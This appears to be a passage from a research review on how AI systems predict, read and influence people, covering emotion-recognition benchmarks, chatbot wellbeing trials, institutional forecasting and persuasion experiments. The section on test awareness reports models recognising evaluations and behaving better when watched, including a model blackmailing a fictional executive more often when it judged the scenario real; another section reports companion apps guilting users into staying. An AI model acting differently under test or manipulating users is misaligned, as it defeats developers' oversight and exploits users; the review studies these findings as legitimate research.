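The test most relevant to influencing people is whether a system can predict how an action will change their responses. Park and colleagues repeated five published experiments with both the participants and their simulations. Simulations based on interviews and survey answers typically produced effects 4.9 times too large, compared with 8.2 times for simulations based on demographics.

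The simulations were much better at ranking the effects. The correlation between simulated and real effect sizes was 0.92, although five experiments are too few to give much confidence in that figure. In one experiment, people showed almost no effect, but simulations based on demographics showed a statistically significant positive effect, and simulations based only on survey answers showed a statistically significant negative effect.

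A simulator that exaggerates every effect could still help someone choose between two messages, since they may only need to know which works better. But these experiments concerned average effects across the whole sample. Tailoring messages requires predicting which one works better for each person, and Park and colleagues say that even predictions for small subgroups need further testing.

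## Inferring emotion: accuracy tests and trials with users

Researchers can check a predicted survey answer by asking the participant. A predicted emotion is harder to check because people may not know or admit what they feel. Many tests therefore use an observer's judgement instead, which makes it easy to confuse several different tasks.

Suppose an office worker writes to a chatbot, "Great, I'll just redo the whole report tonight. Again." One task is to label her emotion as an observer would, probably as annoyance. A second is to infer what she would say she feels, which might be fear, because she has already missed two deadlines. A third is to predict how she will react. Sympathy for her frustration might irritate her, while news that yesterday's draft still exists would calm her. A fourth is to respond suitably, which here means recovering the draft or telling her plainly that it is gone.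 The most calming reply is not always the most suitable one. If the chatbot falsely assured her that the draft was safe, she would be calm until she found out in the morning that it was gone.

Only the first two tasks are affect inference. A system can do well at either of them and still handle her badly.

### Emotions in text

AI systems do best on standard tests of emotional intelligence. One question describes an unpleasant supervisor who leaves Alfonso's workplace, and asks whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) reports how six language models, including ChatGPT-4 and DeepSeek V3, performed on five such tests. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people in the tests' original validation studies.

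Some of the questions are available online, so the models may have seen them in training. But ChatGPT-4 also wrote new versions of all five tests. People found these about as difficult as the originals, and raters thought 88% of the new scenarios did not closely resemble any original one. Memorisation alone seems unlikely to explain this.

However, Alfonso is fictional, and the correct answers came from experts or theories of emotion. The tests therefore measure knowledge of what people typically feel and what usually helps them. The human participants were mostly students and online workers, so the comparison does not show that the models know more than a good therapist.

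Scores are much lower when real people supply the answers. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, asked 123 social media users to label 729 of their own posts using 27 emotions and "neutral". Language models and strangers labelled the posts too, and were scored from 0 to 1 using F1, which rewards finding the user's labels and penalises adding wrong ones. Language models from 2024 scored 0.40, strangers of the same age group, gender and race as the user 0.32, and other strangers 0.28. For both the models and the similar strangers, 38% of the labels they chose were correct, but the models found half of the users' labels and the similar strangers found 29%. Users labelled what they thought a post expressed, which may differ from what they felt when they wrote it.

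*AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed et al., 2026) came closer to measuring feelings. Eleven people had 200 conversations with chatbots and tagged changes in their own mood, using 20 words such as "nervous" and "jittery". Eleven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then predicted the tags. Their F1 scores were between 0.11 and 0.14, and even with partial credit for near misses the best score was only 0.28. Tagging was optional, so a model could lose points for detecting a mood that the participant felt but did not tag. The human comparison covered only seven conversations and did not report scores for mood tags, so it is unclear whether a person would have done better.

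Most models did not score higher overall when they received a participant's psychological profile and mood before the conversation.

### Voice, gestures and faces

Models that process speech often rely more on the words than on the tone. In *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) played models neutral sentences, such as "It's eleven o'clock", spoken in different emotional tones. The models named the right emotion 17% to 35% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Adding the neutral transcript lowered one model's accuracy from 34% to 20%. For laughs, sighs and other sounds without words, no model exceeded 23%, although always choosing the most common emotion would have scored 33%.

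Chen and colleagues did not report how well people do on this task, which is hard for people too. One of the collections of acted speech they used is CREMA-D, whose creators reported in 2014 that listeners identified the intended emotion from sound alone only 41% of the time.

*Generative AI emotion recognition from bodily gestures and vocal tone* (Piterman, Dery and colleagues, 2026) compared how well people and three older Gemini models identified emotions in recordings of actors. The table shows the accuracy of the best model.

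| | Gemini Pro 2 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Voice, all emotions | 47% | 45% |
| Voice, positive emotions | 53% | 45% |
| Voice, negative emotions | 44% | 46% |
| Gestures, all emotions | 71% | 77% |
| Gestures, positive emotions | 85% | 76% |
| Gestures, negative emotions | 59% | 77% |

Gemini matched people at recognising emotions from voice but was much worse at recognising negative emotions from gestures. High accuracy on a single emotion can be misleading. All three models recognised every disappointed voice, but also classified every jealous or sneaky voice as disappointed.

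*RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) found that newer models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, are still weak at naming an emotion from a single utterance, but do better when they can compare it with a reference recording of another emotional state. A voice assistant that talks to the same person every day could collect such references. It may not always need tone of voice, since *On the Contribution of Lexical Features to Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) found that models using only the words can match or outperform acoustic models.

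For faces, Piterman and colleagues cite studies in which ChatGPT-4o beat the human benchmark on "Reading the Mind in the Eyes". Test-takers see photographs of eyes and choose the word that best describes what the person pictured is thinking or feeling. The test's developers took the photographs from magazines and set the correct answers by agreement among judges. They did not ask the people pictured how they felt, so a high score means agreeing with the judges.

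### Do expressions reveal feelings?

Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues argued in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019) that faces are a poor guide to feelings. We could reliably infer anger from a scowl only if people scowled most of the time when angry and rarely otherwise, across situations and cultures. The studies Barrett's team reviewed suggested that adults scowl only about 30% of the time when angry, so a system that relied on scowls would miss most anger. It would also sometimes mistake concentration for anger, because people scowl when they concentrate.

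Alan Cowen and colleagues found more regularity in 2021, when they used a neural network to rate facial expressions in 6 million videos from 144 countries. Sixteen types of expression tended to occur in similar situations around the world. But the network was trained on human observers' labels, and people in the same situation can feel differently. The study is therefore only weak evidence that a system can use expressions to work out what a particular person feels, though it is good evidence that expressions are not arbitrary.

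Speech has a similar problem. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) tested models on recordings of people who had rated their own feelings just after speaking. On a scale where 0 is no agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, an audio model's estimates of how calm or excited the speakers were scored 0.48 against observers' ratings but only 0.03 against the speakers' own. Most models scored about 0.3 on how positive or negative the speakers felt.

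Agreement on positive and negative feelings rose to 0.8 for one language model when the topic was highly significant to the speaker. However, the same model had judged which topics were significant, so it may have selected the recordings in which people stated their feelings most clearly.

Barrett's objection is most serious for systems meant to read feelings from faces, such as software that assesses job applicants. Microsoft withdrew emotion recognition from its face-analysis service in 2022, partly because experts do not agree on what emotions are. The EU restricts the technology in workplaces and schools. The objection also applies to tone of voice, but less to text, because people can write what they feel, although they can also hide it.

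But the objection does not apply to a system that predicts behaviour directly. If customers who frown at a price usually accept a discount, a sales system can learn to offer one without identifying whether a frown means anger or poor eyesight. So a system may be able to influence people even if it cannot infer their feelings.

### Predicting reactions and choosing replies

*Understanding Mental States to Guide Social Influence in Multi-Person Group Dialogue* (Liang and Nakamura, 2026) tested whether models could choose what a character in a story should say to change someone's state of mind, and whether they understood the effect of the remark. On questions about emotion, GPT-4o chose the right remark 74% of the time, compared with 86% for people. It identified the resulting changes correctly only 34% of the time, compared with 78% for people. A system can apparently choose good actions without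 being able to predict their effects, as with the theorem on agents that have only immediate goals.

These numbers warrant caution because a language model wrote the stories, only five graduate students provided the human scores, and the models date from around 2024. One of them, DeepSeek-V2, averaged 4%, far below chance, so some errors may come from problems with the answer format.

The conversations collected by Lubrano and colleagues suggest that reading emotions and choosing replies are largely separate skills. Participants ranked three possible replies at each turn, and the models tried to predict the ranking. Given two of the replies, the best model, Opus 4.7, correctly predicted the participant's preference 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Five of the 11 models did slightly worse than chance at ordering the replies. Yet Opus 4.7 came last at predicting participants'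 yes-or-no answers about how they wanted the chatbot to behave. One of the three replies was always the participant's own draft, so the test may partly measure whether a model expects people to like their own writing. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) similarly found that, among nine models including GPT-5, those that were good at perceiving emotions often failed to stay empathetic through a conversation.

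Training can make a model better at judging whether a reply is suitable. *EmoS* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked models to grade spoken replies from 1 to 4 for emotional intelligence. GPT-4o-Audio gave the right grade 53% of the time, well below human performance, while a model trained for this task reached 84%, close to the human level. But another language model had written most of the replies to fit a particular grade, so the trained model may partly have learned that model's standards for a good reply.

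### Trials of emotional conversations

None of these tests measured how emotional conversations affect people. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues (2025), from MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each participant to one of nine groups, which combined three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) with three types of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended).

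Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness compared with open-ended ones, but tended to reduce emotional dependence on the chatbot. The voice versions initially seemed better than text for loneliness and dependence, but this advantage shrank with heavy use. People who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people.

This last finding does not establish that heavy use makes people lonely. The researchers did not control how much each person used ChatGPT, and lonely people may have used it more. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether using ChatGPT makes people more or less lonely than not using it.

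In a companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang and colleagues used automated classifiers to look for emotional cues in more than 3 million real conversations. A small group of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the cues, so average effects could look small even if a few people are strongly affected.

Some later trials had control groups. Guingrich and Graziano (2025) had 183 people spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to a companion chatbot or playing word games, and found no significant average effect on their social health. Heinz and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot designed for therapy, in a trial of 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety or at high risk of an eating disorder. Symptoms improved more in those given Therabot than in those on a waiting list. That is encouraging, but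 people on a waiting list know they are not yet getting help, which can exaggerate the benefit of treatment.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used steering to control how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its users. In trials with 3,532 people, users found moderately relationship-seeking versions the most appealing and became most attached to them. However, a month of use had no detectable benefit for users' psychological and social health.

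### Appeals at the moment of goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) analysed 1,200 user farewells across six popular companion apps. In roughly two in five, the app responded with an emotional appeal, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving, hinting at something they would miss, or describing the character grabbing the user's arm.

They then tested such appeals on 3,300 American adults. The most effective ones led to up to 14 times as many messages after the goodbye as a neutral farewell. People stayed because they were curious or angry, not because they were enjoying the conversation. The appeals also made them feel manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app, so the tactic may drive users away in the long run.

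This is some of the best evidence that emotional language from a chatbot can change what people do. But the tactic requires hardly any knowledge of the user, because the user's goodbye triggers it. Rules such as China's on human-like services would not cover this tactic if they applied only to emotion recognition.

### Detecting distress and exploiting it

An estimate of someone's mood can be used to help or exploit them. A chatbot that detects that a user is becoming desperate could suggest that she call a friend or a crisis line, or it could offer her an expensive subscription when she is least able to consider it carefully. In 2017, The Australian reported on a leaked Facebook document that described how the company could identify when teenagers felt "insecure" or "worthless". Facebook replied that it did not offer advertisers tools to target people by their emotional state.

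Detecting emotion to help people is technically harder than detecting it to time a sales offer, because mistakes do more harm. A seller loses almost nothing when the detector is wrong. Suppose that 2 in 1,000 conversations involve a serious crisis, and that a detector catches 90% of these but also flags 1% of the others. For every 1,000 conversations, it will correctly flag about 1.8 and wrongly flag about 10, so only 15% of its warnings are correct. A chatbot that contacted someone's family after each warning would frighten many people for no reason, but the mistakes would matter much less if it only offered a helpline number.

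The evidence on accuracy also suggests that models may miss distress. Lubrano and colleagues found that models were worst at tracking the emotions of people whose mood deteriorated during the conversation. With partial credit for near misses, the models scored 0.20 for people with a mental health diagnosis and 0.31 for the others. Only five of the 11 participants had a diagnosis, so the size of this difference is very uncertain.

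### Does inferring emotion increase influence?

No published study appears to have shown that inferring people's emotions, rather than just having a warm or emotional style, gives a chatbot more influence over them. Fang and colleagues varied the voice and the topic, Kirk and colleagues varied how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship, and De Freitas and colleagues varied the farewell. None compared a chatbot that could estimate users' emotions with an equally warm one that could not.

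A 2010 tutoring experiment by Sidney D'Mello and colleagues comes closer. It compared two versions of AutoTutor, a program that teaches through conversation. One version used students' faces, posture and conversation to estimate whether they were bored, confused or frustrated, and responded with encouragement. Students who knew little about the subject learned more from this version in their second session, but students who knew more did not benefit. The experiment did not measure persuasion, and it cannot separate the effect of detecting emotions from that of encouragement, because this version was also more encouraging.

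Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained language models to be warmer and found that the models agreed more often with users' false beliefs, particularly when the user's message expressed sadness. They measured the models' answers but not whether people believed them.

A better experiment would give every participant an equally warm chatbot. In one group, the chatbot would receive a running estimate of the user's own mood. In a second group of the same size, it would receive the estimate for another participant chosen at random. If the first group were easier to influence, the chatbot's warmth could not explain the difference. A third group, with no estimate, would show whether accurate estimates increase the chatbot's influence or wrong ones reduce it. The test would probably still underestimate the effect, because users' messages also reveal their mood.

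The effect might also be small. In the earlier two-message example, a system that guesses each person's group with accuracy q succeeds with probability 0.3 + 0.4q. If the groups were two moods and the system guessed them with 60% accuracy, its success rate would rise from 50% to 54%. Reliably detecting this difference by the usual statistical standards would take about 4,800 people, half in each arm of the trial, which is more than any of these trials had.

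## Models of institutions: simulations, forecasts and awareness of being tested

A system could correctly predict what each person in an organisation will do and still fail to predict what the organisation will do. Suppose an AI agent is handling a café owner's application for a city permit to put tables on the pavement. The clerk has to return any application without a site plan, even if he would like to approve it. Once the application is complete, the fire service has 21 days to object, and a committee of three then decides at its monthly meeting. If the city judges the clerk's office by how fast it closes files, he also has an incentive to reject an incomplete application instead of asking for the missing page. To predict when the owner will get an answer, the agent needs to know these rules, roles, procedures and incentives.

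Even the committee's decision may depend on more than its members' opinions. For example, the city might allow tables only if they leave room for wheelchairs and won't be too noisy.

| | Enough room? | Quiet enough? | Grant the permit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | yes | yes | yes |
| Second member | yes | no | no |
| Third member | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

If the committee votes on the permit itself, it refuses by two votes to one. If it votes on each condition separately and grants the permit when both pass, the café gets its tables. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox. Even with a perfect model of all three members, an agent could not predict the outcome without knowing whether they vote on the permit or on each condition.

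### The same traders under different rules

*Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin, 2026) measured how much rules matter when the participants stay the same. Language models traded in a market as four buyers, each with a private value for the goods, and four sellers, each with a private cost. Chupilkin changed only the trading rules and recorded how much of the possible gain from trade the participants realised.

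| Trading rule | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|
| Central clearing of sealed bids | 88.6% |
| Continuous auction | 71.5% |
| Sellers post prices | 66.5% |
| Buyers post prices | 66.2% |
| Bargaining in random pairs | 56.4% |

The rules also changed who benefited. Buyers received 84% of the gain when sellers posted prices but only 14% when buyers did, because the side posting prices tended to make generous offers.

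Part of the loss from bargaining comes from the rule itself, because random pairing often matches the wrong buyers and sellers. Even if every pair traded whenever a deal was profitable, they would realise only about 84% of the possible gain on average. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 81% in bargaining and 100% under central clearing, about as much as each rule allowed, but only 35% in the continuous auction.

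The experiment is good evidence that changing a procedural detail can change a simulation's result. But no people traded in these markets, and nobody asked the models to predict the effect of a rule change. Researchers need to compare a simulated institution with a real outcome to judge whether it resembles a real one.

### Simulated interest-rate setters

According to *Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs* (2025), the Federal Open Market Committee sets American interest rates by majority vote eight times a year, but many forecasters treat it as a single actor and ignore the disagreements among its members.

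Helm and Dassori (2026), in *A Persona-based Rate Action Index*, simulated 17 of the committee's 19 members separately by giving the language model GPT-4o mini each member's biography and access to their speeches, testimony and remarks at meetings. Before each meeting, the simulated members received the latest figures for inflation, unemployment and interest rates, and answered questions about monetary policy. A program scored how strongly their answers favoured higher or lower rates. The average score formed an index, and a simple classifier used it to forecast whether the committee would raise, hold or cut rates.

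| Method | Correct forecasts, 32 meetings in 2022–2025 |
|---|---|
| Always predict "hold" | 47% |
| Ask each simulated member to vote | 53% |
| Index | 69% |
| Predict the same decision as last time | 78% |

The index beat several economic formulas but not the rule of predicting the same decision as last time. That rule fails whenever the decision changes, which happened seven times, and the index got two of those seven right. The index never predicted a cut, although the committee made six. GPT-4o mini's training data ended in late 2023, and for later meetings the index did no better than always predicting "hold". Some of its success on earlier meetings may therefore have come from information about them in the training data.

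The simulation also reproduced little of how the institution works. The simulated members did not debate, and asking them to vote worked worse than averaging the tone of their answers. Counting only the members entitled to vote improved the score by one meeting.

*FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reproduced more of the committee's procedure. One agent drafted three policy options, and three others, representing typical kinds of committee member, debated them and voted. The best version got 15 of 16 meetings in 2023 and 2024 exactly right and missed the other by a quarter of a percentage point. But another agent told the group what financial markets expected two days before each meeting, when investors have usually worked out what the committee will do. The paper compares the system with statistical models and an earlier simulation, but not with the market's expectations alone,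 so the result doesn't show that the debate added anything to them.

### Votes in the European Parliament

*Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier, 2025) used language models to predict 27,770 votes that 710 members cast on 47 proposals in 2024. The best model, from the Llama 3 family, had finished training before the first of these votes, so it could not have memorised them. For each member, it received personal details such as name, country and party, along with speeches from the debate with the names of speakers and parties removed.

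The model reached a weighted F1 score of 0.79, compared with 0.67 for always predicting a vote in favour. It correctly predicted each political group's majority position 86% of the time, but did worse for groups on the far left and far right. It almost never predicted an abstention, although 6% of votes were abstentions. Members sometimes abstain for strategic reasons, which personal details and speeches may not reveal.

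The researchers then replaced the speeches with versions arguing the opposite side. The score fell only from 0.77 to 0.75, so the model relied much more on who was voting than on what the speakers argued. This reliance works well for routine votes, because members usually follow their party. It would be less useful to a lobbyist who wants to know which argument would change the result. The real parliament never heard the reversed speeches, so nobody knows how its members would have responded.

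Members also influence one another. *Political Actor Agent* (2024) models this in a simulated legislature by letting leading members' votes influence their followers' votes.

### Forecasting verdicts or remembering them

Courts publish thousands of decisions, but a language model may have read them in training. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave ten recent models the facts and central question of 110 US Supreme Court cases. The models' answers matched the Court's ruling 91% of the time, compared with 57% for always giving the more common answer. Zheng and colleagues attribute the models' accuracy mostly to memory.

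To test prediction, they asked the models how a particular justice had answered the question. They withheld the justice's name and provided a profile of his or her legal philosophy, which a model had compiled from earlier opinions. The profile described, for example, whether the justice follows the text of a law or its purpose. Every case had one majority opinion and one dissent, so a model that gave the same answer for both authors would score 50%. The models averaged 62%. They were right about 83% of the majority authors but only 41% of the dissenters, probably because they still tended to repeat the ruling they remembered.

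Agreement between models is not good evidence that a legal forecast is right either. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) tested three older models on questions that had divided judges. The models agreed with the courts only 46% to 54% of the time, but agreed more often with each other.

Testing a model on recent cases makes it less likely that the model has memorised the outcomes. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 22 free-speech cases from the European Court of Human Rights, all published since April 2025. The model predicted 17 or 18 outcomes correctly, depending on the prompt. Always predicting a violation would have got 17 right. When the prompt included an expert's guide to the court's method, law students rated the model's reasoning as more thorough, but its forecasts did not improve.

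These forecasts also had an advantage over real ones, because they used facts from the judgments themselves, which the court wrote after hearing both sides. Such texts sometimes reveal the outcome. *The Judge Variable* (2025) explains that France's Cour de Cassation uses different standard phrases depending on whether it overturns a ruling. A program can predict the outcome from these phrases without learning anything about how the court decides, much as Garg's classifier identified simulated users from their wording.

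*Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026) avoids this problem by using only documents filed before the outcome and testing the system on later cases than those it learned from. It also counts settlement, which depends on the parties as well as the court, as a possible outcome. The forecasts were right for about 60% of documents, while always predicting the most common outcome would have been right for 45%. For about 5% of documents, the system was very confident that a party would win or lose, and 95% to 97% of those forecasts were correct. The best predictor was the outcome of similar earlier cases.

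This seems a more realistic picture of what AI can predict about courts than the 91% figure for the Supreme Court, because only a few cases are nearly certain.

### Knowing the rules and predicting a response

A language model that has read the city's permit code can recall the fire service's deadline, though what it recalls may be out of date. Suppose the café owner now offers to remove two tables. The committee might decide this month, or the application might go back to the fire service for another 21 days. The code may not cover this case, and the answer may depend on how the office has handled similar changes. Only a system that can predict how the institution will respond to this new action has an institutional model in the strict sense.

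These forecasting studies tested predictions of what institutions did, not of how they would have responded to a different filing or argument. The European Parliament study came closest by reversing speeches, but it did so only in the simulation. In a direct test, a system would predict how an office will respond to several versions of an application, and researchers would then submit one version chosen at random. They would need the office's consent, since the test uses its time.

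There is also less evidence on institutions than on individuals. Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people, and Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on the choices of about 60,000. The studies of institutions used 32 meetings, 47 proposals and 22 human rights cases. With 32 meetings, an accuracy of 69% has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points either way, so Helm and Dassori's index may be more or less accurate than predicting that each decision will match the previous one.

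More data on some institutions will arrive slowly. A committee that meets eight times a year makes 80 decisions in a decade, and its members and circumstances change over that time. Researchers also can't ask it to repeat a decision two weeks later, as Park and colleagues did with their participants, so they don't know how accurate a forecast could be.

### Finding gaps in the law

An institutional model could also reveal where rules have unintended effects. *Legal Zero-Days* (Sadler and Sherburn, 2025) studies legal flaws that cause serious disruption as soon as someone discovers them, without a court case or a new law. Its main example is Australia's constitution, which has barred dual citizens from parliament since 1901. In 2017 several politicians turned out to hold a second citizenship under another country's law. The deputy prime minister had to resign, and the crisis lasted about 18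 months. The problem came from how the constitution interacted with foreign law, so nobody could have found it by reading the constitution alone.

To test whether AI could find such flaws, Sadler and Sherburn had lawyers subtly change existing laws. One change narrowed some definitions so that the law no longer prohibited much of the conduct it was meant to stop. Six models from mid-2025 then looked for the flaws. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found 10% of them, with a margin of error of 13.5 percentage points.

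The lawyers had cut the laws down to the relevant sections, which made the test easier than a real search. But only the planted flaw counted as correct, and real legislation may contain many flaws, so the test was also harder in that respect. The result is more than a year old, so it is weak evidence of how well the best current models would do.

Finding a gap in tax law can directly save a taxpayer money. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) reports that a language model found an apparently new way to reduce American taxes. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025) describes a more systematic method, which translates tax law into a formal language that a planning program can use. The translated law works much like an explicit world model because it specifies how each transaction changes a taxpayer's position. The program then searches for a sequence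 of transactions that lowers the tax.

Like a robot planning in a flawed simulator, the program may exploit an error in the translation instead of a real gap in the law. It may also find a scheme that fits the text but that a tax authority would challenge. To predict that challenge, it needs a model of the authority as well as the law. Governments can use the same search to close gaps before a law takes effect.

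### What models know about their own testing

For safety, the most important institution is the one that develops, tests and monitors the AI system. *AI Awareness* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines situational awareness as accurately representing one's environment and anticipating how it will change, and treats awareness of other people's minds separately. AI safety researchers often use the term more narrowly to mean a model's knowledge of what it is and of its present circumstances, including whether it is being tested.

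The Situational Awareness Dataset, which Rudolf Laine and colleagues published in 2024, has more than 13,000 questions of this narrower kind. Some ask for facts about language models, and others ask a model to recognise its own writing or tell whether a text comes from a test or from real use. All 16 models tested did better than chance, but even the best, Claude 3 Opus, was well below the human baseline on some tasks. Those models are now old, and a high score would mainly show that a model can recall facts and classify its situation. Developers deliberately teach models some of these facts, such as their own names.

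In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues measured more directly how well models recognize tests. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models how likely each was to be a test. In a random pair of one test and one real example, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the test the higher rating 83% of the time. People did so 92% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

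In an experiment like this, the question itself prompts the model to consider whether it is being tested, but models can also raise the possibility unprompted. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI found that recognition of tests rose from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental training run. This suggests that training can make models more alert to tests, but one run is not enough to establish how common this is.

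A system needs only a state representation to recognise a test. An institutional model would also predict how the developers will respond, for example by retraining the system or delaying its release if it fails the test. Recognition rates do not measure whether a system can make such predictions.

### Why recognising a test makes the result less informative

Developers test a model to estimate how it will behave in real use. If the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the estimate can be wrong even if the developers recorded every answer correctly.

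Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the tests it does not recognise and in none of those it does. If it recognises 2% of the tests, the developers will observe misbehaviour in 9.8% of all tests. If further training raises recognition to 20.6%, they will observe it in 7.9%. The model will appear about a fifth safer, although it still misbehaves in 10% of the tests it does not recognise. At 90% recognition, they would observe misbehaviour in only 1% of all tests.

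Real models probably don't switch so completely, but there is evidence that recognizing a test affects their behavior. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional executive in 55% of cases when it stated that the situation was real and 6.5% when it stated that it was in a test. This comparison alone does not establish that recognizing the test reduced the blackmail, because the model may have been more suspicious of some versions of the story for other reasons. Apollo Research and OpenAI found causal evidence in a separate 2025 study, where models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of a test than when they were unaware.

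A test could also make a model look more dangerous than it is, because a model that takes the scenario for fiction might do things that it would not do to real people.

Developers could discard the tests in which a model's output identifies the situation as a test, but the remaining tests would be unrepresentative, probably more realistic or more ambiguous than the discarded ones. A model may also recognise a test without its output mentioning it. Probes could in principle detect this recognition, but like the probes for users' age and class, they might only pick up differences in wording.

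## Randomised experiments on persuasion: does knowing the person help?

A system can predict people well and still have little influence over them. To measure influence, researchers randomly assign people to different conversations and compare how their opinions or actions change. These experiments provide strong evidence that AI can persuade people in text conversations, even better than skilled humans can, but much less evidence that it does this by working out what a particular person thinks.

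### How far AI moves opinions

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 UK adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The model argued for a political position, and participants rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and typically moved ratings about 9 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

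Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

The researchers also told the models to use different strategies. Presenting as many facts and as much evidence as possible worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the prompt only told the model to be as persuasive as it could. Two strategies that depend heavily on understanding the listener did worse than this basic prompt. These were deep canvassing (asking about someone's views and listening before making an argument) and moral reframing (tying the argument to the person's own values). This is only weak evidence that understanding people doesn't help, because the models may have carried out these strategies badly.

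Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. Overall, an automated fact-checker rated 81% of the models' claims accurate. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was prompted to concentrate on facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. For GPT-4.5, accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

The false claims themselves probably didn't persuade people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The false claims more likely appeared because a model producing many claims runs out of true ones it can recall.

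### Debate champions and professional canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with people who are unusually good at persuasion. Its four experiments involved 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers did not tell these people whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

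The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinions on ten political issues, compared with a chat about a neutral topic. The AI models moved opinions by about 13 points.

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
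| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of these debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues themselves, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. None of the human persuaders did reliably better than the AI average.

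The AI's main advantage seems to be how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to about the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. But length and speed changed along with the number of claims, so the experiment does not prove that fewer claims made the AI less persuasive.

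People were poor at noticing inaccurate claims. They were about as likely to think a persuader had made things up when a large share of the persuader's claims were false as when a small share were.

Most of the effect had worn off when Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 participants again in September 2026, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. A single conversation with AI therefore has a small lasting effect, but the effect of many conversations is unclear.

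The researchers also tested whether AI could persuade people to donate money. Participants talked to either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, Claude raised the average donation by 21p and the canvassers by 7p. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

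The participants in these trials were paid volunteers who had agreed to a conversation, unlike the Reddit users in an undisclosed experiment discussed in a later section. People who encounter a persuasive chatbot in everyday life can ignore it.

### What personal data adds

None of these comparisons between AI and humans shows whether knowing the listener helps.

The best-known evidence that personal information helps comes from Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025), who had people debate either GPT-4 or another person. Some debaters received demographic details about their opponent. According to *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), GPT-4 with these details was more persuasive than humans in roughly two-thirds of trials. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports an 81.2% increase in the odds of persuasion, but describes it as the gain over a persuader without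 personal data. This seems to be a mistake, because raising even odds by 81.2% gives odds of 1.812 to 1, or a probability of 64%, which is close to the two-thirds figure for GPT-4 against humans.

The mistake matters because GPT-4 with personal data differs from a human opponent in more than the data, so comparing the two does not isolate the data's effect. In the same experiment, GPT-4 without the data did not reliably beat human opponents. This suggests that the data helped but does not establish it, because one comparison can be statistically significant and another not, even when the two results do not differ significantly from each other.

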